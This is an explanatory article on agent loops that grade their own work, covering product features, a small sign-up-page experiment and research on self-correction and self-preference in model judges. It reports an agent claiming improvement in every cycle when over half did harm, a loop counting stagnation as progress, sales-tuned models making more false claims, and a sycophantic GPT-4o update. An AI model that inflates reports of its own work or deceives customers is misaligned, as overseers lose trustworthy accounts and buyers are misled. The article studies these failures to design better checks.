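Outcomes, the ready-made loop described in the first section, comes closest to Rajasekaran's design. Its grader doesn't see the writer's reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence the grade. Anthropic suggests that customers without a rubric give Claude an example of good work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria.

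When it launched the feature in May 2026, Anthropic reported that agents using Outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In its internal tests, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't give the number of tasks or say who judged success. It also didn't separate the effect of the grader from that of having a written rubric, which Rajasekaran found could improve even a first draft.

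This grader is harder to tune than Rajasekaran's. Anthropic returns an explanation of which criteria passed or failed but hides the grader's internal reasoning. A customer can see that a bad headline passed, but may not be able to see that the grader identified the fault and then dismissed it. Rajasekaran looked for this pattern in his logs.

With the `/goal` command, the user types a condition, such as "all tests pass", and after each turn a small model decides whether the work has met it, hasn't met it yet or never can. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this model can't open files or run commands, so the condition must be something that Claude's own output can demonstrate. "The length check reports no headlines over 30 characters" is a better condition than "Every headline fits the limit", because the result of the check appears in the conversation. Without that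 result, the grader may have to rely on the writer's claim or count the characters itself. Anthropic also offers a "Stop hook", which can run the user's own script after each turn to decide whether the agent may stop.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent that does the work also decides whether it has finished. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the agent to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as files, test results or measurements, before marking the goal complete. Running out of budget doesn't count as completion. The guide recommends that a goal state the desired result, the evidence that would prove it, what must not get worse, the resources the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt and when it should give up. One example asks the agent to reduce the delay at an online checkout to below 120 milliseconds on a set benchmark while all correctness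 tests still pass.

A goal like that gives the agent little room to grade itself generously, because 135 milliseconds is a fail no matter who does the grading. Research goals leave more room. In OpenAI's demonstration, Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper whose original training data and random settings were unavailable. The goal required a report that separated what it had reproduced from what it had only approximated or couldn't attempt, and Codex produced a partial reproduction and labelled it as partial. OpenAI advises against using a goal when it is unclear what counts as finished. For the bottle shop, that would rule out "make the headlines sound like us", the kind of criterion on which Rajasekaran found self-assessment least reliable.

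## The view that only evidence from outside the loop should pass an item

A grader that can open a web page and click its buttons can discover that the sign-up form is broken, but it can't tell whether visitors will fill in a working form, because nobody has visited yet. Reading the page more carefully wouldn't help, so Park and Choi think a better grader is not enough.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an agent's work from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader with access to the database can check that immediately, whereas no such record exists yet for a new headline.

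This shows only that a grader can't confirm success by reading. It might still predict success, so the disagreement is over whether its predictions are good enough to justify releasing an item. Park and Choi are pessimistic because a strong model's changes almost always look plausible, and plausibility is a poor guide to whether a change works. They cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect on the measured result or made it worse.

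David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on training agents by trial and error, also object to judging in advance. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that an agent can't discover better strategies if its judge undervalues them. If the shop's editor rejects every odd-sounding headline, nobody will find out if one of them would have doubled the clicks. People can still supply the evidence, but they have to report on a result, such as whether a cake tasted good, instead of approving the recipe.

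### An agent, a sign-up page and three gates

Park and Choi tested their argument by having an agent edit a small web application through which people sign up for a service. The agent could change the landing page, the sequence of steps and the marketing copy, and its goal was to increase sign-ups. In each cycle it proposed a change, and a gate decided whether to keep it. After a rejection, the page went back to the last accepted version. Park and Choi kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and varied only the gate:

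- The self-report gate accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit was an improvement.
- The model gate used a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of additions such as testimonials and longer copy, which can bloat a page and reduce sign-ups.
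- The outcome gate accepted a change only if a group of simulated users produced more sign-ups than before.

A formula simulated the users. It calculated the probability of a sign-up from four properties of the page: whether it had a clear call to action (such as a sign-up button), how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the copy was. A program then counted the sign-ups in a fixed group. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so only changes to the page could change the count. The program recorded these counts under all three gates, which made the other two gates' mistakes visible.

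Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks with no route between them, so the agent could not reach the count. Before every run, they confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator even with its exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

Each gate controlled three runs of six cycles, for 18 proposals per gate and 54 in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. Each gate received the same number of these bad proposals, 10 out of 18, but the gates differed in what they let through. The page started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

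| Gate | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that did harm | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated outcome | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The self-report gate let every proposal through, and its runs ended 19% below their peak. The model gate accepted 4 of the 10 proposals that brought no gain and rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements. A stricter grader would not have fixed both problems, because this one was already rejecting changes worth 7, 15 and 16 sign-ups.

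The model's reasons for approving changes sounded sensible, even when the changes reduced sign-ups. It approved a styled banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that made signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It approved a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the product), saying it added no clutter, and sign-ups fell by 10. The model could work out the page size and word count from the files, but it didn't know how much either mattered to these users.

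### Three steps up and three steps down

In one run under the self-report gate, the agent made these six changes:

| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before sign-up | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a benefit in the headline and a clear call to action | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the call to action | 98 |
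| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | 91 |

The agent predicted that every change would raise sign-ups, and the gate accepted them all. According to Park and Choi, the early changes worked because the page had large, obvious faults, so plausible fixes were also effective. After the third cycle, those faults were gone, and the agent kept making plausible changes that no longer helped.

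This is a problem for anyone who tests a self-grading loop before trusting it, because this agent would have judged correctly every time in a three-cycle trial.

### When the answer is on the page

Park and Choi also ran a control task on which their argument predicts a model grader should do well. They replaced the hidden sign-up count with five requirements that a reader could check on the page: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of copy. The same model grader now made no false passes and no false rejections. After the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and the grader rejected those edits because they met no further requirement. Under the self-report gate, half of the accepted changes still achieved nothing, even though the requirements could be checked on the page.

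In an earlier version of this task, 17% of the model grader's passes were false. Park and Choi were cutting off part of the grader's input and not showing it exactly what the agent had changed. When they fixed both problems, the false passes disappeared. A team with a disappointing grader should check what input the grader receives before buying a stronger model.

The control supports the argument, but the two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in where the answer is found. Checking for a form and counting words is easier than weighing the effects of a redesign. A better-controlled comparison would keep the original task and give the grader the simulator's formula. If the grader's errors then disappeared, missing information would be by far the best explanation for them.

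Park and Choi also examined why the outcome gate had done well. The gate had told the agent how many sign-ups each change gained or lost, which might have helped it choose its next change. In three more runs, the agent learned only whether the gate had accepted or rejected its proposal. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Three runs are too few to rule out some benefit from the numbers, but most of the advantage seems to have come from keeping harmful changes off the page. Over a very long run, an agent that sees exact figures could also work out the formula behind them and tailor its changes to it, which is harder to do from accept-or-reject verdicts alone.

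### What simulated users can't show

For marketing copy, the main weakness of the experiment is that its formula for simulated users included the length of the copy but not its meaning, so a true promise and a false one of the same length had the same effect. A testimonial made the page longer and heavier but couldn't increase anyone's trust. The model grader applied conventional wisdom about real people, and the simulator scored it against a formula that left most of that wisdom out. The experiment therefore shows that a grader makes mistakes when it lacks information about how its audience responds, but not how often a grader would be wrong about real readers.

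Park and Choi partly accept this. They say that the size of the gap depends on the weights in their formula, and that they claim only that the gap exists and which direction it runs. They argue that real users also defy expert expectations, which is why companies run live experiments.

The study was also small. It tested one agent, and the model grader's error rates rest on 18 decisions. A program that accepted nine of those 18 proposals at random would have sorted them at least as well about 32% of the time. Park and Choi write at one point that the grader's verdicts were effectively independent of the outcome, but it accepted 63% of the improvements and 40% of the other changes. That gives a kappa of about 0.22, which is compatible with either a weak ability to tell good changes from bad or none. Final sign-up counts also varied widely. The three runs under the outcome gate ended at 130,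 117 and 92, so the worst of them finished only one sign-up ahead of the self-graded run that fell to 91.

The study's design guaranteed the outcome gate's perfect record. The gate accepted a change only when the count rose, and the same count defined a correct decision, so the gate couldn't make a mistake or let the page decline. Park and Choi say this plainly and base their argument on the errors of the other two gates.

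Their paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers. They registered their hypotheses before measuring but hadn't completed their procedure for freezing them. The registered definition of a false pass covered only changes with no effect, and they later widened it to include harmful ones. The wider definition makes more sense, but under the original one all three gates would have had no false passes. The planned full study, with more models and a second source of outcomes, will be a much better test.

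### Building the gate into a working loop

The idea for the experiment came from a consumer web service where an agent loop ran for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its analysis of it also counted as progress. When the operators began judging cycles on outside evidence, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing things. This is a single anonymous case with no comparison, so it can't establish what caused the change.

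Park and Choi recommend running the grader as a separate process on its own schedule. It reads the database, the site's analytics, the code history and an append-only log instead of the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't later describe a week without sign-ups as a success. If nothing has changed, the grader writes a rejection file, which the next cycle has to read first. Park and Choi add a routine in which the agent challenges its own assumptions and a scheduler that restarts dead sessions, but they tested neither. An agent platform can supply the scheduling, but the owner of the business has to decide what counts as progress.

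This design is more lenient than the gate in the experiment. When the results haven't changed, the grader can still accept a cycle that presents a code change or a live web address as evidence. This allows for work that takes time to show results, since a new page may need weeks to attract visitors. But the agent produces both kinds of evidence itself, and they prove only that it published something.

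### When outside evidence passes the wrong thing

In the run that reached 104 sign-ups, the last gain came from removing a verification step. In another run, the agent removed email verification, which confirms that an address belongs to the person who typed it. Sign-ups rose by 7, which the outcome measure recorded as an improvement. The model grader rejected the change because it would merely inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. The experiment counted this as one of the grader's three false rejections, but a company that needs to reach its customers by email would probably reject the change too.

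The bottle shop could easily make the same mistake. "Free Shipping on Every Bottle" may well draw more clicks than an honest headline. A gate that counted only clicks would pass it and reject the correction.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. Another model played the shoppers, 20 characters who each chose between two pitches for the same product. One training method rewarded only the winning pitch, and the other also taught the models to predict the shoppers' comments. A separate model then checked whether new pitches misrepresented the product.

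| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Selecting for sales did not stop misrepresentation from rising in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and "sales" here means contests won above an even split. The results don't fit a simple trade of honesty for sales, because Qwen's misrepresentation rose most while its sales hardly changed.

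Replacing the simulated shoppers with people might not have helped. El and Zou showed human participants 925 pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. These were stated preferences, not purchases, and El and Zou don't report whether the false claims appealed to people. But a check based on such preferences would have favoured the trained model, which made more false claims.

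A larger failure involved real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results and released the update in April 2025. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably contributed.

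This case counts against a strict version of the third view. Evidence from real people outside the loop favoured release, but the testers' impressions were the better guide. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results look good.

Park and Choi acknowledge that a narrow outcome measure can recreate the original problem, and they suggest combining several signals or adjusting the count for quality. For example, verified sign-ups would be a better measure than all sign-ups, and for the bottle shop, purchases minus returns would be better than clicks. But some faults may never show up in the sales figures, so the shop would still need a factual check that no number of sales could override.

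### The cost of waiting for an audience

Supporters of the other two views can reply that live evidence is slow and expensive, and that it puts bad copy in front of real customers. According to Anthropic, A/B tests take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and cover only the changes a company deploys. They also give little information about why one version did better. Monitoring a live product finds problems only after they reach users. Automated graders can check thousands of items before anyone sees them.

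The traffic requirement alone would stop many shops. Suppose 5% of the people who see an ordinary headline click on it, and the shop wants to detect a headline that raises this to 5.5%. A conventional test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about 31,000 views of each headline. Testing a batch of 100 headlines would take over 3 million views.

A shop could use less data, but then its outcome gate would make mistakes too. With 2,000 views per headline, the better one would show the lower click rate about a quarter of the time. A gate that accepted any rise would also pass about half of the changes that make no difference. Park and Choi's gate avoided this problem because their simulated users responded instantly and without noise. They also didn't test whether the benefits of such a gate justify the resources it needs.

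Outside evidence can be used to train the writer instead of testing every item separately. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that trains the writer on the measured performance of ads. In a large A/B test, advertisers who used the trained writer had significantly higher click-through rates and created more variations of their ads. The test supports the writer as a whole, so an individual headline could still be bad.

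Such training needs a fair measure of success, because a popular product attracts clicks even with a dull description. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore compares each generated text with the human-written text for the same item:

```
gain = click-through rate of generated text − click-through rate of human-written text
```

A model grader may also be good enough for some decisions about outcomes. *GAUGE* (2026) tested an automated gate on 25 agents that carried out tasks for simulated customers. The gate's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from a program that verified the results. But the satisfaction scores, including those from a panel of three people, were unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. A company could reasonably have used this gate to choose an agent, but should not have taken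 customer satisfaction as proof that a task was done.

Park and Choi consider an outcome gate a waste of effort for short or one-off jobs and for work whose success a reader can verify. It can also be too strict, because it rejects useful maintenance that leaves the numbers unchanged and any change that has to make things worse before they get better.

An outcome gate also can't approve an advertisement that nobody has seen, so other checks have to come first. In the bottle shop, a headline that passed the length rule, the factual check and perhaps a model's assessment of its tone could be shown to a small share of customers. It could then be shown to everyone else if sales in that trial were good enough.

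## Whether a model can find and repair its own faults

Until customers see a headline, a loop has to rely on its own checks. Treating the model's own approval as enough assumes that the model can fix its mistakes, which takes four abilities. Suppose the writer produces "750 ml Bottle, Free Shipping" and the shipping claim is false. The model has to notice that something is wrong, identify the shipping claim as the fault, replace it with something true, and leave "750 ml" alone. If it doesn't notice the error, the headline gets a false pass, and if it misidentifies the error, it rewrites the wrong words. Leaving correct text alone matters most when a headline has no faults, because any change could introduce one.

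### Being told that an answer is wrong

Some early experiments on self-correction did not test whether a model could find its own errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that several well-known results, including Reflexion's on question answering, relied on the correct answers. A program compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so the model never had to detect an error and could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

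Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help, for up to two rounds. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

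The common-sense questions have five options each. A program that crossed out every rejected option and guessed among the rest would have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 88% in two rounds, so the answer key alone could explain most of that gain. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed correct mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Rewording the request for feedback changed the size of the losses but didn't produce a reliable gain.

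Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's most impressive results, on a task that involves writing a text with 20 to 30 given keywords. The first prompt never clearly asked for all the keywords, while the feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the keywords in a single call, and revising with Self-Refine's prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Tests of a loop should therefore give the model the full rubric before the first draft, so that gains from better instructions aren't credited to the loop.

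Huang and colleagues studied reasoning in 2023 models. They accept that self-correction may work for style or safety, where a model can judge its own output better than it can judge its reasoning.

### When self-correction worked

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and concluded that models could generally repair a response when given reliable feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves. No study in the review showed convincing success in general tasks from simply prompting a model to criticise its own work.

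The survey identifies three conditions under which self-correction worked. The first is that checking is much easier than writing, as when the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately. For example, given a list of politicians born in New York, a model can check each name. The second is reliable feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running a program. The third is large-scale training in giving feedback or making corrections, often with more than 100,000 examples.

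Kamoi and colleagues also say that a fair test should give the writer the best available prompt and, as far as possible, the same information as the reviser. If only the reviser sees the bottle's product page, an improvement may just mean that the writer needed the page too.

### Errors in a model's own text

Later work has examined why models miss errors that they know how to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

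blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply / success with the error in the user's message)

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the same mistakes appear in its own replies instead of in users' messages. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 mistakes by users but only 28 of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the mistake but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary examples of good answers almost never contain a correction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are trained on data that contain many corrections, and they had a small blind spot or none.

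The 64.5% figure comes from planted mistakes, and Tsui cautions that it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which he treats as a lower bound on the errors they knew enough to catch. Changing the apparent author did not lead the models to catch the rest, which weakens the case for relying on a fresh context alone.

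A grader's verdict may depend more on whether it sees the reasoning behind an answer than on whether it wrote the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a model passed answers at similar rates whether it was grading its own work or acting as an outside judge, but the rates changed significantly when it couldn't see the reasoning. This is a reason to show the grader the headline and the product page, but not the writer's argument for the headline.

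Even reasoning models still have difficulty locating errors. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), they struggled to find where researchers had altered a chain of reasoning, and they did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. An extra review may also add little if the model already corrects itself while it works. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from additional correction steps in the models it classes as reasoning models.

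### Repairs and damage

A net score can hide a lot of damage. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted repairs and losses separately when newer models revised their answers without outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The others were difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as percentages of all questions, show how much the task matters:

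| Task | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logical conditions | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, open answers | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku switched about a quarter of its answers between right and wrong, and its score fell by half a point. On the logical conditions, it improved by 18 points and kept all its correct answers. Across the reasoning tasks, models gained more where answers were easier to verify. These results are more favourable than those of 2023. Stav and colleagues found an overall improvement on every benchmark when they pooled the models.

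The experiments included Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, but no long-form writing. Clues resemble headlines in that there is no single correct one, and how well one works depends on how someone else reads it. When asked to reconsider, Haiku replaced its clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, two of them significantly, so the failure is not general. A content team can easily check for it by asking a model to review headlines that an editor has already approved, since a model that rewrites nearly all of them isn't distinguishing good headlines from bad ones.

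### Spending the same budget on new attempts

A loop that drafts, criticises and rewrites uses several model calls, which could instead generate several independent answers. When a question has one correct answer, the usual way to combine these answers is to choose the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting.

Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a debate in which copies of a model criticised each other's answers to school mathematics problems. With six responses each, the debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. Extra attempts therefore explain the debate's advantage over a single answer at least as well as criticism does.

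Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated this kind of comparison with stricter statistics, counting every token each method generated. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons at equal token counts. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output. The difference was reliable in ten of these, but in only two after correcting for 36 tests. Even with the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. The published version of Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong, and the smallest model never retried because it judged every answer correct.

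Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, found that revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points and that answers changed little after four rounds. In 49% of first revisions, the model reproduced its solution exactly. They used this repetition as a signal to stop revising and start a new attempt. With equal computation, their method matched voting on three of five mathematics tests and did worse on two. An unchanged draft shows only that the same request will produce no further change, so a loop shouldn't treat it as a pass.

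Both studies used small models on mathematics, and other results are more favorable to revision. In *PAG* (2025), a small model trained to correct itself gained more from one round of correction than from four times as much computation spent on parallel answers. Training can also make a model much better at judging its own solutions, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models repaired programs using real error messages. For all but the smallest of the four models, this matched or beat five independent attempts and used fewer tokens. These results fit the conditions in Kamoi and colleagues' survey.

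Voting can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and reasoning may make this worse by concentrating the model's errors (*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, 2026). Voting also doesn't work for headlines, since 20 good ones may all be different. The bottle shop could instead draft more headlines, grade each one once and keep the best. But human judges in the Self-Refine study preferred one revised output to four independent drafts, so the mathematics results may not carry over to headlines.

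### Whether feedback directs the repair

A loop's scores may rise because the writer uses the feedback, or because it produces variations and the grader keeps those that happen to score well. There is reason to suspect the second explanation for systems that rewrite prompts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that these systems often improve performance, but that the improvement was about as large when the feedback relied on deliberately wrong labels.

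*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations. A program picks one of an agent's failures at random and shows it to the editor, the model that revises the agent. If the editor uses what it sees, its revisions should repair that failure more often than the others. The study recommends recording whether each revision repaired the failure shown, how many of the other failures it repaired, and which correct answers it lost.

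The first test used public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that has coding agents rewrite the code of coding agents and keeps the better versions. Across 145 revisions, the agents repaired 8.3% of the failures they were shown and 11.6% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more for the failures shown. A typical edit in the main run repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

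Yet the best agent in that run scored 50%. Rong He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average, keeping the system's rules for choosing which agents to build on. The best simulated score was typically 51%. This shows that selection could have caused the rise without the feedback. It doesn't prove that selection did, because the simulation used measurements from the same run.

Feedback could still be useful despite the results in the logs. The system asked for general improvements, and the agent that changed the code never saw the failure. Also, if an edit fixed the cause of every failure, the failure given as feedback would be no more likely to be fixed than the others.

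In two controlled studies, the model making the revisions received more direct evidence of the faults. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 questions by following written instructions. It then received one of its wrong answers along with the correct one, and revised the instructions.

| Starting instructions | Shown failures repaired | Other failures repaired | Average change in score |
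|---|---|---|---|
| No known faults | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| Deliberately faulty rules added | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

The feedback clearly guided the repairs, but when the instructions were sound, the revisions repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. The faulty instructions left more room for improvement because one bad rule, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, caused many failures.

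The model sometimes misdiagnosed the fault even when given the correct answer. One planted rule required counts in words, so the agent wrote "five" when the test expected "5". In six of 12 such cases, the model wrongly concluded that the agent had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly.

The second study kept the failure fixed and varied the feedback. Qwen repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and could be due to chance. Qwen also broke far fewer correct answers (5% to 7%), probably in part because the format rules were now outside the text it could edit.

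On new questions, revising the sound instructions did not raise the average score, even after eight rounds. Removing the bad rounding rule raised it by about 14 points, with similar results from three different procedures. In a separate test, where an agent wrote small programs to look up shop data, a similar failure was as useful as the failure itself because both often came from the same bug. An unrelated failure was much less useful.

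These experiments revised instructions and code, not finished text, and the controlled ones used only small models. But the same doubt applies to a loop that revises headlines. About 75% of Amazon's unfiltered ads passed the relevance threshold. If fresh drafts for the failed headlines passed at that rate, a loop that ignored every critique and wrote a new draft each time would get about 98% of them through within three attempts (1 − 0.25³). A high pass rate after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that the writer used the feedback.

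### What this means for the four kinds of criterion

A rule can detect when text is too long and report the exact excess, so the model only has to shorten it. Shortening was the part that proved hard for Amazon's headlines.

Factual claims about a product suit self-correction if the model has the product page. It can split "750 ml Bottle, Free Shipping" into two claims and look for each one on the page. Without the page, it has nothing to check the claims against, like the models that Huang and colleagues asked to review their answers without giving them the correct ones.

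How well a model can correct brand tone is harder to predict from this research. A model may well notice and remove slang or an exclamation mark, but a complaint like "doesn't sound like us" is hard to trace to specific words. There is also no correct answer to return to, so the model can keep replacing acceptable headlines, as Haiku did with its clues.

None of the four abilities is of much use for clicks until the model knows how the audience responds.

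### An experiment for content

A shop could answer the question for its own copy by adapting Rong He's method. It would collect headlines that an editor had rejected, with a model's critique of each, and randomly assign them to four groups. In the first group, the writer would revise each headline using the critique of that headline. In the second, it would use a critique of a different headline that had failed the same criterion. In the third, it would see the headline and an instruction to improve it, but no critique. In the fourth, it would write a new headline without seeing the old one. All groups would use the same model, rubric, product page and token budget, and the grader would not choose among the results.

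Editors would then compare each revised headline with the original, without knowing which group it came from. They would record whether the revision removed the original fault, whether it removed any other faults, and whether it lost anything good. The test should also include some headlines the editors had approved, along with the model's critiques of them, to measure needless damage. Detecting a rise in successful repairs from 60% to 75% would take about 150 rejected headlines per group.

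If true critiques beat the swapped ones, the writer is using their comments on the particular headline. If both kinds do equally well and beat the bare instruction, the critiques are probably working as general advice, which the shop could put in the first prompt. If new drafts do as well as any revision, the shop can drop the critiques and generate more drafts instead. A fifth group, with critiques written by an editor, would show whether a weak result came from the model's critiques or from its ability to act on them.

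## Whether the grader shares the writer's errors: circular evaluation

A separate grader only helps with mistakes it doesn't make itself. Suppose the writer assumes that online shops ship for free and writes the headline "Free Shipping on Every Bottle". A grader with the same assumption and no product page to check will pass the headline, and so will two more graders of the same kind. The three passes are weak evidence that the headline is accurate, because they all rest on the same wrong assumption.

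### Five ways a grade can depend on the writer

The grader may read the writer's conversation, including the argument for the headline. It may be the same model in a fresh context, with the same gaps in its knowledge. Even a different model may have been trained on much of the same text, sometimes including text that the writer's model generated.

The rubric can also pass the writer's error to the grader. Anthropic suggests that customers without a rubric have Claude write one. If Claude leaves out delivery costs, a Claude grader may have no criterion for failing the free-shipping headline. A reference answer from the same model is just as risky, because it may contain the mistake the grader should catch.

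Human labels can depend on the model too. If an editor sees that a headline scored 5 out of 5 before labelling it, the score may influence the label and make the grader seem more accurate than it is.

| Separation | Dependence it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Grade in a fresh context | Shared conversation | Shared model, training data and rubric |
| Grade with a different model | Shared model | Shared training data and rubric, and the conversation if the grader reads it |
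| Have a person write the rubric from the source | Model-written rubric | Shared model and training data |
| Hide the grade from human labellers | Labels that echo the grade | Everything that affects the grade itself |
| Measure what customers do | All five, for the result measured | A badly chosen measure |

Products often provide one separation without another: the `/goal` grader still reads the writer's conversation, and the Outcomes grader is still the same model.

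### Whether models favour their own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from other sources. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether this happens because models recognise their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better and, separately, which was its own. They presented every pair in both orders because the order alone often changed the answer.

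The models favoured their own summaries. Only one of two models can have written the better summary of an article, so their preferences for their own work should add up to one, but the total was higher. GPT-4 could also distinguish its own summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels. When the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the one labelled as theirs, but only for one of the two collections of articles. Panickssery and colleagues regard these results as evidence that recognition causes self-preference,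 though not as proof.

A model could favor its own text because the text is familiar, without recognizing it as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most models rated more predictable text higher whether or not they had written it, and a model's own text tends to be the most predictable to it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models could not reliably identify their own writing. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a different style reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Perplexity probably isn't the whole explanation either, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and length.

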